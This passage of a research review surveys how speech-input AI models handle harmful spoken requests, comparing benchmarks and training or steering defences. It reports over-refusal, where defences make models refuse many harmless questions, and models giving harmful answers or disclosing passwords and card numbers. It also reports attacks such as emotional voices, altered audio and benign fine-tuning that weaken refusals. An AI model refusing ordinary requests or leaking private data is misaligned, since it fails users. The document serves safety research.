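Private data was an exception, even though the risk was still in the words. Some test items ask the model to repeat, format or save details such as a password or a card number. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them in 23.9% of the written items and 81.2% of those in varied speech, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 68.5% to 90.1%. The open models disclosed them in about two-thirds or more of the written items but slightly less often in speech, so only the Gemini models did worse in speech. The same two Gemini models refused more of the plainly harmful requests in speech, so good behaviour can carry over for one kind of request and not for another, even within one model.

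### Earlier models, emotional voices and real speakers

Eighteen months before VoxSafeBench, models often failed to refuse spoken requests that they refused in text. VoiceBench, by Chen and colleagues, also used a speech synthesiser to read the AdvBench requests aloud.

| | Refused in writing (%) | Refused in speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.5 | 11.3 |
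| VITA | 95.2 | 26.7 |
| Mini-Omni | 86.3 | 37.1 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 92.9 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| DiVA | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Moshi | – | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 98.7 |

LLaMA-Omni and the cascade both use the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as their backbone. The cascade refused 510 of the 520 spoken requests, while LLaMA-Omni refused 59. LLaMA-Omni still refused nearly all written requests, so a developer who tested it only with text would have missed the problem.

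Poor comprehension doesn't fully explain the loss. LLaMA-Omni and DiVA both did little better than guessing on spoken multiple-choice questions, yet DiVA refused almost all the harmful requests.

In October 2025, Feng and colleagues tested whether a speaker's emotion affects how safely models respond. They synthesised each AdvBench request in a neutral voice and in five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness), each at three strengths, keeping the words and speaker the same. An emotional recording entered the set of 8,320 only if at least three annotators agreed on its emotion and strength. They counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase and, separately, those that GPT-4o judged harmful. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the five emotions for five of their ten models.

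| | No refusal phrase: written (%) | Neutral voice (%) | Emotional voices (%) | Harmful answer: written (%) | Neutral voice (%) | Emotional voices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.1–0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1–0.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 4.6–23.7 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.1–8.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.9 | 8.5 | 7.8–13.0 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 2.8–4.8 |
| SpeechGPT | 8.8 | 34.6 | 22.3–30.8 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 12.8–16.3 |
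| SALMONN 7B | 19.8 | 82.7 | 85.3–91.3 | 23.7 | 34.2 | 21.7–32.2 |

Emotion had the clearest effect on MiniCPM-o, which gave harmful answers to 6 of the 520 written requests and 17 of those spoken in a neutral voice. Mild or moderate anger made almost no difference, but intense anger raised the number to 88. The most harmful emotion varied by model, and none had much effect on Qwen2.5-Omni. Feng and colleagues also conclude that moderate emotion is often more dangerous than strong emotion. That was true of five of the ten models, and most of the differences were small.

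Fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. Angry requests drew the fewest refusals from SALMONN 7B, yet only 22.3% of its answers to them were harmful, slightly less than for written requests. Many of its answers must have neither refused nor helped. Averaged over all the voices, six of the ten models gave harmful answers more often to spoken requests than to written ones, and four gave them less often.

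*RedVox*, from June 2026, is the main recent evidence that safety training on text does not carry over to speech. Savoldi and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-realtime-2, using recordings of 26 volunteers in five languages. The volunteers read the harmful content aloud, and a short written question followed each recording. Models gave harmful or borderline answers most often in this spoken format, with the rate reaching 44% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Across all types of request, plainly unsafe answers were about twice as common in the other languages as in English (10.0% against 5.1%).

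The researchers also gave the models the whole request in writing, with a recording of silence or background noise attached. This raised the share of harmful or borderline answers for most of the open models, by up to 20 points for Voxtral. The recordings contained no words to mishear, so the mere presence of audio can apparently weaken refusals.

### Why the results disagree

Results depend a lot on which models are tested. VoxSafeBench covers models that its researchers picked for strong audio understanding, while VoiceBench and the emotion study include small and early ones. A model's age explains only part of the difference. Qwen2-Audio showed no loss of safety with speech in 2024, whereas Voxtral, a 2025 model, refused only 60% of Foo and Lee's spoken requests and gave fully harmful answers to about a quarter of the requests in RedVox. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness,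 Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared just two models and found systematic differences between results for spoken and written prompts. They argue that tests should separate models by how they take in speech.

The requests differ as well. AdvBench consists of blunt demands that most models recognise, and since it has been public for years, developers may have trained against it. Nearly a third of RedVox's requests concern stereotypes, such as the claim that men can't do the dishes, and many of the answers are borderline but still count towards the headline figure of 44%. The two recent benchmarks, VoxSafeBench and RedVox, both tested Qwen3-Omni, and their results for it mostly agree. It refused about 98% of VoxSafeBench's English requests, and only 3.4% of its answers in RedVox were plainly unsafe. RedVox's spoken version also leaves half of each request in writing,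 so it differs from the written version in more than sound.

The scoring method also affects how safe a model appears. In VoiceBench, Chen and colleagues searched for refusal phrases, so a confused but harmless reply counts as a failure. VoxSafeBench's rules count an informal deflection as a refusal if it contains nothing harmful. Savoldi and colleagues put harmless misunderstandings in a separate category, which held 9.9% of the answers from GPT-realtime-2, the safest model in their test.

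All these studies score text, so we can only infer how safe the spoken answers are. Chen and colleagues scored text because some of the models in VoiceBench can't speak, Foo and Lee's measure uses only the first text token, and the judges in the other studies read written answers. The inference is usually reasonable because speech tends to follow the text that guides it. But the two can differ, as they did more often in Moshi's second voice after preference training.

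### What harmless training does to refusals

The argument for inheritance also assumes that refusals survive later training. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tested this in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, using Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. They fine-tuned each model on spoken factual questions about topics like history and geography, as a company might when adapting a model to its own recordings. They froze the audio encoders and trained only small LoRA adapters in the backbone.

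The researchers then used a speech synthesiser to read out AdvBench and SafetyBench, a set of 939 requests that also covers discrimination and misinformation. A classifier judged the models' written answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers after training on randomly chosen portions of the harmless questions.

| | Before (%) | A quarter of the data (%) | Half (%) | Three quarters (%) |
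|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, AdvBench | 7.7 | 13.8 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, SafetyBench | 11.7 | 19.6 | 21.8 | 24.7 |
| Kimi-Audio, AdvBench | 4.6 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 32.7 |
| Kimi-Audio, SafetyBench | 14.2 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, AdvBench | 0.2 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SafetyBench | 3.4 | 19.3 | 22.4 | 21.9 |

The rate of harmful answers rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Qwen2.5-Omni had done better than almost any other model in the tests of whether safety training carries over to speech, and before this training it gave harmful answers to only 1 of the 520 AdvBench requests. After training on half of the harmless questions, it gave harmful answers to 64. A model that very reliably refuses harmful spoken requests can therefore lose much of that reliability through ordinary training unrelated to safety.

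Kimi-Audio's results are harder to interpret. Its rates stayed nearly flat or fell until the largest portion of data, and then jumped. The table has no error bars, so some of this may be chance. Kimi-Audio also trained for more passes through the data than Audio Flamingo 3, at ten times the learning rate, so differences between the models may reflect training settings as much as design.

A general decline in ability doesn't explain the loss of safety. The researchers tested spoken reasoning in one version of each model that had become much less safe. Kimi-Audio's score fell 5.3 points and Audio Flamingo 3's fell 4.0, while Qwen2.5-Omni's rose 0.7.

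Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. Training on a dataset with worked-out reasoning raised the AdvBench rate by less than a point and lowered the SafetyBench rate in both models tested. In the WavAlign experiments, SFT made VITA-Audio safer, but DPO on text tokens made it less safe. A developer can't tell in advance whether a new round of training will make a model more or less safe, so each round needs a safety test with spoken requests.

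### Recognising harm without refusing

To find the cause, Roh and colleagues examined the internals of two of the models. Before fine-tuning, harmful requests produced a strong refusal signal in the backbone's late layers, roughly layers 20 to 26 of 28. After fine-tuning on speech, that signal collapsed. Because the encoder was frozen, it still delivered the same information about each request. The researchers therefore conclude that the models still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them.

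Other results fit this conclusion. Foo and Lee could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, but removing the direction that separated them at that layer barely affected refusal. In VoxSafeBench, when asked to identify English items with passwords and similar data in clear speech, Gemini 3 Flash did so correctly for 98.0% of them, but it disclosed the data in 88.8% of them.

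The conclusion is stronger than the direct evidence supports. Freezing the encoder keeps the backbone's input the same, but fine-tuning changed the backbone, so it might now process that input differently. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the researchers also had to estimate the refusal signal from 519 refusals and only one harmful answer.

To test whether speech itself was the cause, they fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on written transcripts of the same questions, this time using a non-random subset. For Audio Flamingo 3, training on transcripts cut the rate of harmful answers to spoken AdvBench requests from 7.7% to 2.1%, while training on the recordings raised it to 20.2%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, both raised the rate, transcripts to 16.3% and recordings to 9.4%.

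Roh and colleagues attribute the contrast to the models' designs. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses sound through a projector, which they think places speech far from the region where text training taught the backbone to refuse. Qwen2.5-Omni passes on its encoder's output almost unchanged, so training on either text or speech disturbs the same region. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two models that differ in many other ways can't confirm it.

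One of the two defences the researchers tried screens out part of the harmless data before training. With this screening, Audio Flamingo 3 ended up safer on every test than it began, and Kimi-Audio did on most, but Qwen2.5-Omni still became less safe in 11 of 12 comparisons.

The other defence adds a written instruction to refuse illegal, harmful or unethical requests when the model is in use. In a version of each model that fine-tuning had made much less safe, this cut the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench to 0.6% or less. On SafetyBench, the rate fell to 0.4% for Kimi-Audio and 5.9% for each of the other two models. For Qwen2.5-Omni, that is still higher than the original model's 3.4%.

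A one-sentence instruction can bring the refusals back, which is probably the best evidence that the models still recognise harmful requests. But Roh and colleagues report no matching test with harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would have scored just as well.

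## Training speech models to refuse without refusing too much

The simplest way to teach a speech model to refuse is to fine-tune it on examples of refusals. Developers take harmful questions from a text dataset, convert them to audio with a speech synthesiser, and pair each recording with a refusal. They usually add harmless questions with ordinary answers, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything.

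How well this training works depends a lot on which harmless questions it includes. If the harmful examples are like "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" and the harmless ones are like "What is hot cold cognition?", the model can tell them apart by the word "kill" alone, and may then refuse someone who asks how to kill weeds. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, therefore had GPT-4 Turbo change one to three words of each harmful question to make it harmless. The dog question became "How do I teach my dog to befriend cats?" Because the two versions share nearly all their words, the model has to learn from the difference in what the speaker wants.

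### Four ways to imitate a refusal

The researchers took 700 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a text safety dataset, with 50 from each of its 14 categories, and made a harmless twin for each. They fine-tuned three generations of speech-input models from Qwen, training LoRA adapters in the backbone and leaving the audio encoder frozen. They began with four kinds of SFT:

- In full-answer training, the model imitates complete answers to 1,400 random questions from the part of BeaverTails with safe answers.
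- In first-word training with twins, the model learns only how to begin. The target is "I", as in "I'm sorry", for a harmful question, and the model's own usual first word for its twin.
- First-word training with unrelated questions is the same, except that random harmless questions replace the twins.
- In recovery training, the model also practises breaking off a harmful answer within the first ten tokens and refusing.

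The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers to spoken questions accompanied by a written instruction, and how often it refused harmless questions. The last row shows the researchers' own method.

| Training | Qwen-Audio: harmful answers (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Qwen2-Audio: harmful answers (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni: harmful answers (%) | Harmless refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
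| None | 56.7 | 1.1 | 28.1 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Full answers | 24.9 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 0.7 | 34.0 | 0.3 |
| First word, twins | 7.6 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 10.1 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| First word, unrelated questions | 2.1 | 18.1 | 1.9 | 16.6 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Recovery | 0.3 | 85.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 34.2 |
| Reshaping | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Imitating full answers did not cause over-refusal, but it didn't reliably make the models safer, and it more than tripled Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of harmful answers. This may be because many answers in the safe part of BeaverTails simply answer a harmless question, such as whether healthcare is free in the US. Training on them may have weakened the models' inherited refusals, much as harmless fine-tuning did in Roh and colleagues' experiments.

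Over-refusal appeared once training directly targeted refusal. First-word training with unrelated harmless questions made Qwen-Audio refuse 18.1% of harmless requests, and using the twins instead cut that to 7.8%. With the twins, the model also gave harmful answers somewhat more often, as expected if it had stopped treating every alarming word as a reason to refuse. Recovery training made Qwen-Audio almost perfectly safe but left it almost useless.

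### Moving questions instead of imitating answers

Reshaping, the method in the last row, needs no example answers. It works on the final layer's output at the last position of the prompt, the vector from which the model predicts the first word of its reply. The model scores a word by multiplying each number in this vector by a fixed weight for that word and adding the results. Yang and colleagues use the weights for "I", because the Qwen models' refusals start with that word.

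They first need an example of what refusal looks like inside the model. Qwen-Audio refused none of the harmful questions, so the researchers added a written hint that the question breaks the safety policy and asked for a refusal. They recorded the vector for each harmful question with the hint, subtracted the vector for its harmless twin without the hint, and averaged over the 700 pairs:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{700}\sum_{n=1}^{700}\Big(v_0(\text{harmful}_n,\ \text{hint}) - v_0(\text{harmless}_n)\Big)$$

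Here v₀ is the vector from the untuned model. The average shift Δ also contains differences that have nothing to do with refusing, since "kill" and "befriend" mean different things. To remove some of these differences, the researchers calculate how much each number in Δ raises the score for "I". They keep the numbers that raise it most and set the rest to zero. The result is Δˢ.

In an invented example with three-number vectors, the shift is (0.4, 0.3, 0.6) and the weights for "I" are (2, −1, 0.5), so the contributions to the score are +0.8, −0.3 and +0.3. The second number lowers the score, so Δˢ replaces it with zero, giving (0.4, 0, 0.6). Adding Δˢ to a question's vector raises the score for "I" by 1.1, and subtracting it lowers the score by the same amount.

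Training then moves the two kinds of question in opposite directions:

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} v_0 + \Delta^s & \text{if the question is harmful}\\ v_0 - \Delta^s & \text{if it is harmless}\end{cases} \qquad L = \sum \lVert v_\theta - \text{target}\rVert^2 + \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

The model being trained produces v_θ, and the loss grows with its squared distance from the target. The last term penalises moving the weights θ away from their starting values θ₀. First-word training also teaches the model how to begin its answer to a harmless question, but reshaping goes further by pushing that question away from refusal. Ten passes through the data took about 35 minutes on two GPUs.

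On average, the reshaped models' refusal rate on harmless questions was 0.88 points higher than that of the untuned models. Reshaping cut harmful answers about as much as first-word training with twins did in two of the models, and somewhat less in Qwen2-Audio. When the models received the question as sound alone, the share of harmful answers fell from 6.2% to 2.4% for Qwen2-Audio and from 8.6% to 1.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni. (Qwen-Audio doesn't accept sound alone.) The two newer models lost little general ability, but Qwen-Audio's score for spoken chat fell from 6.03 to 5.43 out of 10.

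Without the weight penalty, Qwen2-Audio refused 9.1% of harmless questions instead of 2.1%. That was nearly as many as after first-word training, which had used the same penalty. Keeping more of the shift reduced harmful answers but increased refusals of harmless questions. With the strongest eighth of the shift's numbers, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 8.4% of questions and refused 1.4% of the harmless ones. With about half of them, the rates were 5.7% and 3.9%.

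Yang and colleagues rank the methods by subtracting the rise in needless refusals from the fall in harmful answers. This treats harmful and harmless requests as equally common, although most are harmless. Suppose Qwen2-Audio gets 990 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones, all similar to the test questions. First-word training with twins would prevent about 2.5 harmful answers and add about 87 needless refusals, while reshaping would prevent about 2.2 and add about 7. Whether preventing another 0.3 harmful answers justifies 80 more needless refusals depends on what people ask, but the harm would have to be very serious.

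A method that targets the first word could in principle produce an "I" and then a harmful answer. Foo and Lee found that all 300 stored refusals from Qwen2.5-Omni began with "I'm", so the word is a good marker of refusal for that model. But when they changed four models' tendency to open with a refusal, the answers often changed in some models and never in another. The reshaping results don't depend on the first word predicting a refusal, because the test counts harmful answers.

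### Which harmless requests?

The low over-refusal rates also depend on the test questions. Even the untuned Qwen2-Audio refused only 1.3% of them, which suggests that few were borderline. Other researchers have tested the same model on harder questions.

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses harmless counterparts to harmful questions, much like those of Yang and colleagues. For a question about faking a bank statement, the counterpart is "How can I obtain an official bank statement?" *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) converts the harmless prompts of XSTest to synthetic speech. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combines alarming speech with background sound that makes it innocent. In an invented example, someone asks how to knock a man out in the next round, over the bell and crowd of a boxing match.

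| Harmless requests | Refused by untuned Qwen2-Audio (%) |
|---|---|
| General audio tasks | 1.2 |
| Yang and colleagues' test questions | 1.3 |
| Alarming speech with an innocent background | 17.8 |
| Twins of harmful questions | 21.6 |
| Spoken XSTest | 36.8 |

The tests detect refusals in different ways, so small differences between their results mean little, but a range from 1% to 37% for one model mostly reflects differences in the questions. A developer's report that over-refusal rose by less than a percentage point is not very informative unless the test includes harmless requests that sound harmful.

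AOR-Bench, released in June 2026, covers the widest range of current models. It takes the sound from 50 background scenes generated with the video model Sora 2 and combines each with ten spoken requests. Varying the speaker's gender, emotion and speed brings the total to 3,000 recordings. Three people checked 50 of them. By majority vote, they judged that 92% sounded harmful without the background and 95.3% were harmless with it.

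All 12 models refused some of these requests. Refusal rates ranged from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 42.8% for GPT-Audio, 43.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni. These rates don't measure how often the models refuse everyday requests, because every item was designed to sound harmful.

A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement either. GPT-Audio-Mini refused only 20.2% of requests with an innocent background, but AOR-Bench also reports a score that combines this rate with the share refused without the background. Together, these figures imply that GPT-Audio-Mini refused only about 26% of the same requests without the background. For GPT-Audio the implied share is about 42%, nearly the same as its rate with the background, so the background made almost no difference. Qwen2-Audio did far better, refusing about 83% without the background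 and 17.8% with it.

Models often seem to fail to detect background sound or to ignore it when deciding whether to refuse. Adding a written description of the scene made every model refuse less. Telling GPT-Audio to reason about the whole scene before answering cut its refusal rate from 43.0% to 18.0%, while a system prompt that stressed safety raised some models' rates to as high as 100%. How much a model should rely on background sound is less clear, because anyone can play crowd noise from a second phone. A model that accepts every innocent setting would pass this test but be easy to fool.

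### Training on altered recordings

Plain harmful questions are also easier for a model to handle safely than recordings altered to make it comply with a request it would normally refuse. Clean training speech contains no examples of such recordings. *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, Interspeech 2025) presents a form of adversarial training, which adds altered recordings to the training data and teaches the model to refuse them.

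Their training alternates between two kinds of pass through the data. One trains the model to refuse altered versions of 4 hours of synthetic harmful speech, and the other trains it to give helpful answers to up to 150 hours of harmless questions. The researchers made new alterations against the current model each time, so it could not simply memorise the old ones. They compared the result with plain safety tuning on unaltered speech, using two models that answer in text, with backbones of 800 million and 3 billion parameters.

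| Safe answers to harmful questions (%) | Larger model, clean speech | Larger model, strongest alteration | Smaller model, strongest alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 59.1 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| Plain safety tuning | 97.0 | 48.5 | 7.6 |
| Adversarial training | 100.0 | 71.2 | 33.3 |

The paper reports gains of 45% to 300% over plain tuning, depending on the model. The smaller model had the larger percentage gain but still failed on two-thirds of the altered questions.

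The amount of harmless speech in the mix made a surprising difference. With 25 hours, the larger model gave safe answers to only 18.2% of the altered questions, well below plain tuning. That share rose to 60.6% with 50 hours and 71.2% with 150. The smaller model did best with 50 hours, and Alexos and colleagues suspect that it overfitted when given more. Although harmless data alone can erode refusals, it can evidently support them when the model is also trained to refuse.

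The test has only 66 questions, so the larger model's lead over plain tuning amounts to 15 answers. The AI judge also flagged only 65% of the answers that people considered unsafe, so the true safety rates are probably lower for every version. The researchers report no over-refusal rate, and they check relevance only on harmful questions. A model that also refuses harmless questions, such as those about household bleach, could therefore still get the perfect score on clean speech.

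### Safety training without recordings

The methods described so far need speech, though it can be synthetic. In *SEA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025) wanted a method that would also work for kinds of input that no generator can produce. They noticed that a training example doesn't have to make sense to a person, as long as the model processes it as it would real input.

SEA starts with the vectors that the audio encoder produces for silence. It freezes the model and adjusts only these vectors until the model, when asked what activity the audio contains, describes a chosen harmful one. Finding the vectors takes about 12 seconds for Qwen2-Audio. The researchers then replace the harmful phrase in the original written request with "this activity", so that only the synthetic vectors contain the harmful content. They train the model on the vectors and reworded requests together, with an ordinary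 safety dataset of 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples.

They tried this with SFT and DPO, and compared it with the same training on plain text. The table gives Qwen2-Audio's rates of harmful answers and its score for spoken chat, where 10 is best.

| Training | Whole request written (%) | Whole request spoken (%) | Harmful phrase spoken, rest written (%) | Spoken chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
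| None | 14.7 | 7.7 | 24.1 | 5.47 |
| Text only, SFT | 5.1 | 4.8 | 21.4 | 5.58 |
| SEA, SFT | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 4.87 |
| Text only, DPO | 6.6 | 4.9 | 18.9 | 5.58 |
| SEA, DPO | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 5.57 |

Training on text alone made the model safer when the whole request was spoken, which is further evidence that refusals can carry over from text. With DPO, adding the synthetic vectors made the model almost no safer on these requests. The vectors helped more when requests were split between speech and writing. Text-only training left most of the harmful answers to those requests, while SEA removed nearly all of them. Split requests are also the format closest to SEA's training examples.

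SFT produced the safest model but made it worse at conversation. Lu and colleagues recommend DPO, which did not lower the chat score. That result is plausible because DPO keeps the model close to its starting point. But the chat score is the only evidence that the model stayed helpful, and such scores are a poor measure of over-refusal.

Lin and colleagues tested two written prompts that tell Qwen2-Audio to decline unethical requests. The stricter prompt raised refusals of harmful questions from 62.0% to 90.0%, but it also raised refusals of their harmless counterparts from 21.6% to 63.6%. It had little effect on general audio tasks, where refusals rose from 1.2% to 2.6% and the quality score fell from 7.43 to 7.31.

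### Steering a model while it answers

SARSteer uses activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal vectors while it answers and leaves its weights unchanged. To find the vector, SARSteer runs 100 harmful spoken questions through the model twice, once alone and once with the written sentence "I cannot assist with that." The vector is the average difference between the model's internal vectors in the two runs, which gives the direction of refusal.

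Adding this direction to every request would also push the model towards refusing harmless ones. The researchers therefore run the 100 harmless twins through the model and use principal component analysis to find the ten directions in which their vectors vary most. They remove the part of the refusal direction that lies along those ten and add a tenth of what is left. This is meant to keep steering from changing the features that distinguish one harmless request from another.

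On Qwen2-Audio, harmful answers to the spoken questions fell from 51.6% to 10.8%. To account for needless refusals, Lin and colleagues average the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless twins not refused. This balanced score rose from 70.2% to 80.0%, while both written prompts lowered it. However, the score can rise even if needless refusals increase. A model that refuses 95% of the harmful questions and 35% of the twins would also score 80%.

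Two more familiar kinds of steering failed in Lin and colleagues' tests. They conclude that vectors from speech are unsuitable for steering because harmful and harmless speech are too far apart inside the model. One of the failures has a simpler explanation. As the paper defines it, that method adds the average for harmless questions minus the average for harmful ones, which makes a harmful question look harmless. This should lead to more harmful answers, and their rate did rise to 84.0%. When Foo and Lee added the opposite difference, harmful minus harmless, to harmless spoken requests in Qwen2.5-Omni, the model leaned strongly towards refusing. This doesn't explain the other failure, which used a direction from complying to refusing.

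The main difficulty is choosing how strongly to steer. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Omni with a direction shared by text, sound, images and video. They tried three strengths on requests split between text and audio.

| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 98.3 |
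| 0.02 | 97.7 | 96.4 |
| 0.05 | 99.6 | 86.7 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 48.4 |

The weakest steering achieves most of the benefit and lowers acceptance by two points. Increasing the steering until the refusal rate is perfect raises that rate by 2.3 points but lowers acceptance by another 48. A developer who tunes only for safety will pick the setting in the bottom row.

Their full method, OmniSteer, trains small networks that choose the strength for each request and layer. On fully spoken requests from BeaverTails, it raised Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal rate for harmful requests from 81.7% to 96.7%, but lowered its acceptance rate for harmless ones from 86.0% to 76.0%. Wang and colleagues stress that general ability was unharmed. Their general benchmark supports this, but the ten-point drop is still a heavy loss for users with harmless questions.

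AEGIS makes a similar choice more directly. A small network reads the model's middle layers and estimates the risk of the request. Safety adapters in the later layers act only if the estimated risk is high enough, and in proportion to it. Like earlier work on lost refusals, this relies on the observation that a model can register harm in its middle layers and still fail to refuse. When Liao and colleagues removed the risk estimate and left the adapters on for every request, over-refusal on spoken XSTest rose by 21.9 points instead of 5.3, while safety stayed about the same.

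They also ran rival methods on Qwen2-Audio, using three sets of requests designed to get past refusals.

| Defence | Harmful answers, set 1 (%) | Set 2 (%) | Set 3 (%) | Change in over-refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | – |
| Written safety prompt | 9.7 | 27.0 | 33.9 | +12.0 |
| Reshaping | 11.6 | 26.3 | 38.7 | +11.3 |
| SARSteer | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | +41.6 |
| OmniSteer | 12.2 | 17.0 | 43.0 | +0.8 |
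| AEGIS | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

Reshaping raised over-refusal by 11.3 points here, compared with 0.75 points for the same model in the Reshaping paper. SARSteer made the model refuse most of the harmless prompts. OmniSteer did little harm because it had little effect on the model.

The comparison's setup favours AEGIS because its developers ran every method themselves and retrained the rivals on their own data. As a result, reshaping was trained without the word-for-word twins it was designed to use. Yang and colleagues also designed reshaping for plain questions and warn that disguised ones may still get through. Even so, the size of the change suggests that the 0.88-point figure will not hold for harder harmless requests. AEGIS also raised over-refusal by an average of 6.3 points across six models when its training included examples from the same benchmarks, and Voxtral Small went from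 refusing 3.2% of the harmless prompts to 10.9%.

### Preference training for spoken refusals

Few researchers have used DPO or reinforcement learning specifically to improve refusals that a model speaks aloud. SEA applies DPO to refusals, but its model answers in text. Moshi speaks and became safer after DPO, but most of its preference pairs concerned timing or general quality. In 2026, reinforcement learning for speech models has mostly rewarded relevance, expressiveness and turn-taking.

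GRPO would teach a model little from blunt requests that it always refuses, because the method needs answers to the same request that earn different rewards. Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones could be more useful. If a model refuses the question about befriending cats in two of eight attempts, rewarding the six helpful answers would directly discourage over-refusal. For the question about killing cats, training would reward refusals instead. If it rewarded only refusals of harmful questions, it would not teach the model to tell the two kinds of question apart.

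## Safety that depends on who is speaking and how

Training with near-identical questions teaches a model to notice when one word changes what the speaker wants. Sometimes the words are the same, and the safe answer depends only on the voice or the background sound. If an adult asks how to light a gas stove, the model should give the steps, but if a six-year-old asks, it should say to fetch an adult. If someone whose speech is slurred because they are drunk asks for driving directions home, a taxi number is a better answer than a route. If someone asks about an embarrassing diagnosis while another person can be heard in the room, the model should check with the speaker before saying anything more aloud.

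A cascade misses all three cues unless its developers add separate detectors. An end-to-end model receives the cues, but refusal training on text or neutral synthetic speech does not teach it to use them.

### Hearing a cue and acting on it

Wang and colleagues built half of VoxSafeBench for such cases. In that half, the words of each request stay fixed and one thing in the sound changes. A text model and then a human reviewer confirmed that a neutral adult in a quiet room could ask each question and expect a direct answer. The models being tested receive a written reminder that the right response may depend on who is speaking, how they sound and what is happening in the background. The reminder leaves out the specific cue and the expected answer.

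An AI judge passes a response if it names the cue and then either warns the user or declines the request. A generic warning that doesn't mention the cue fails. In a separate test on the same recordings, the researchers asked the models about the cue directly, for example whether the voice was a child's or an adult's. The table shows how often each model recognised the cue when asked and how often it acted on the cue when answering the request.

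| | Child's voice: recognised (%) | Acted on (%) | Slurred speech: recognised (%) | Acted on (%) | Bystander: recognised (%) | Acted on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 1.3 | 0.3 | 72.4 | 1.4 | 35.0 | 4.5 |
| MiMo-Audio with reasoning | 9.5 | 2.0 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0 | 0.5 | 61.2 | 12.6 | 61.0 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni with reasoning | 92.0 | 18.5 | 81.6 | 25.9 | 77.0 | 50.3 |
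| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 2.7 | 57.5 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4 | 49.3 | 90.0 | 40.3 | 80.5 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1 | 39.5 | 92.5 | 76.1 | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| People | 98.5 | – | 98.0 | – | 97.5 | – |

Qwen3-Omni recognised nine in ten of the child voices but adjusted its answer for only 2 of 400. GPT-4o-Audio answered all 400 as if an adult had asked, including one about how to drill holes in a wall. No model adjusted its answers for a child's voice even half the time. Only Gemini 3 Pro did well with bystanders.

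The recognition scores should be read with caution. Kimi-Audio scored 1.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so nearly all the recordings in that test must have contained a child. A model that always answered "child" would have scored about 100% without using the audio.

The researchers also checked what happened when they put the cue in writing, for example by adding "The speaker is a child." This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score for child voices from 39.5% to 85.0%, so it usually responds appropriately when the cue is written but often fails to when the cue is only audible. Qwen3-Omni with reasoning rose from 18.5% to 58.0%, so it still often gave a child plain instructions when told in writing that the speaker was a child. A written sentence also draws attention to the cue in a way that a voice doesn't, so the comparison may overstate how much of the problem comes from having the cue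 only in the audio.

Anger was harder for the models. In one request, an agitated speaker who has just sharpened a kitchen knife asks how to use it. Even when the anger was stated in writing, Gemini 3 Pro acted on it in only 32% of cases. VoxSafeBench attributes this to the model not knowing that it should calm the speaker first. The expected answer may also be too cautious, since an angry person may only want help preparing food.

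When three adults re-recorded some of the tests, no average changed by more than 3.2 points. But they did not re-record the child voices or the slurred speech, so the results for those two cases are based almost entirely on synthetic audio.

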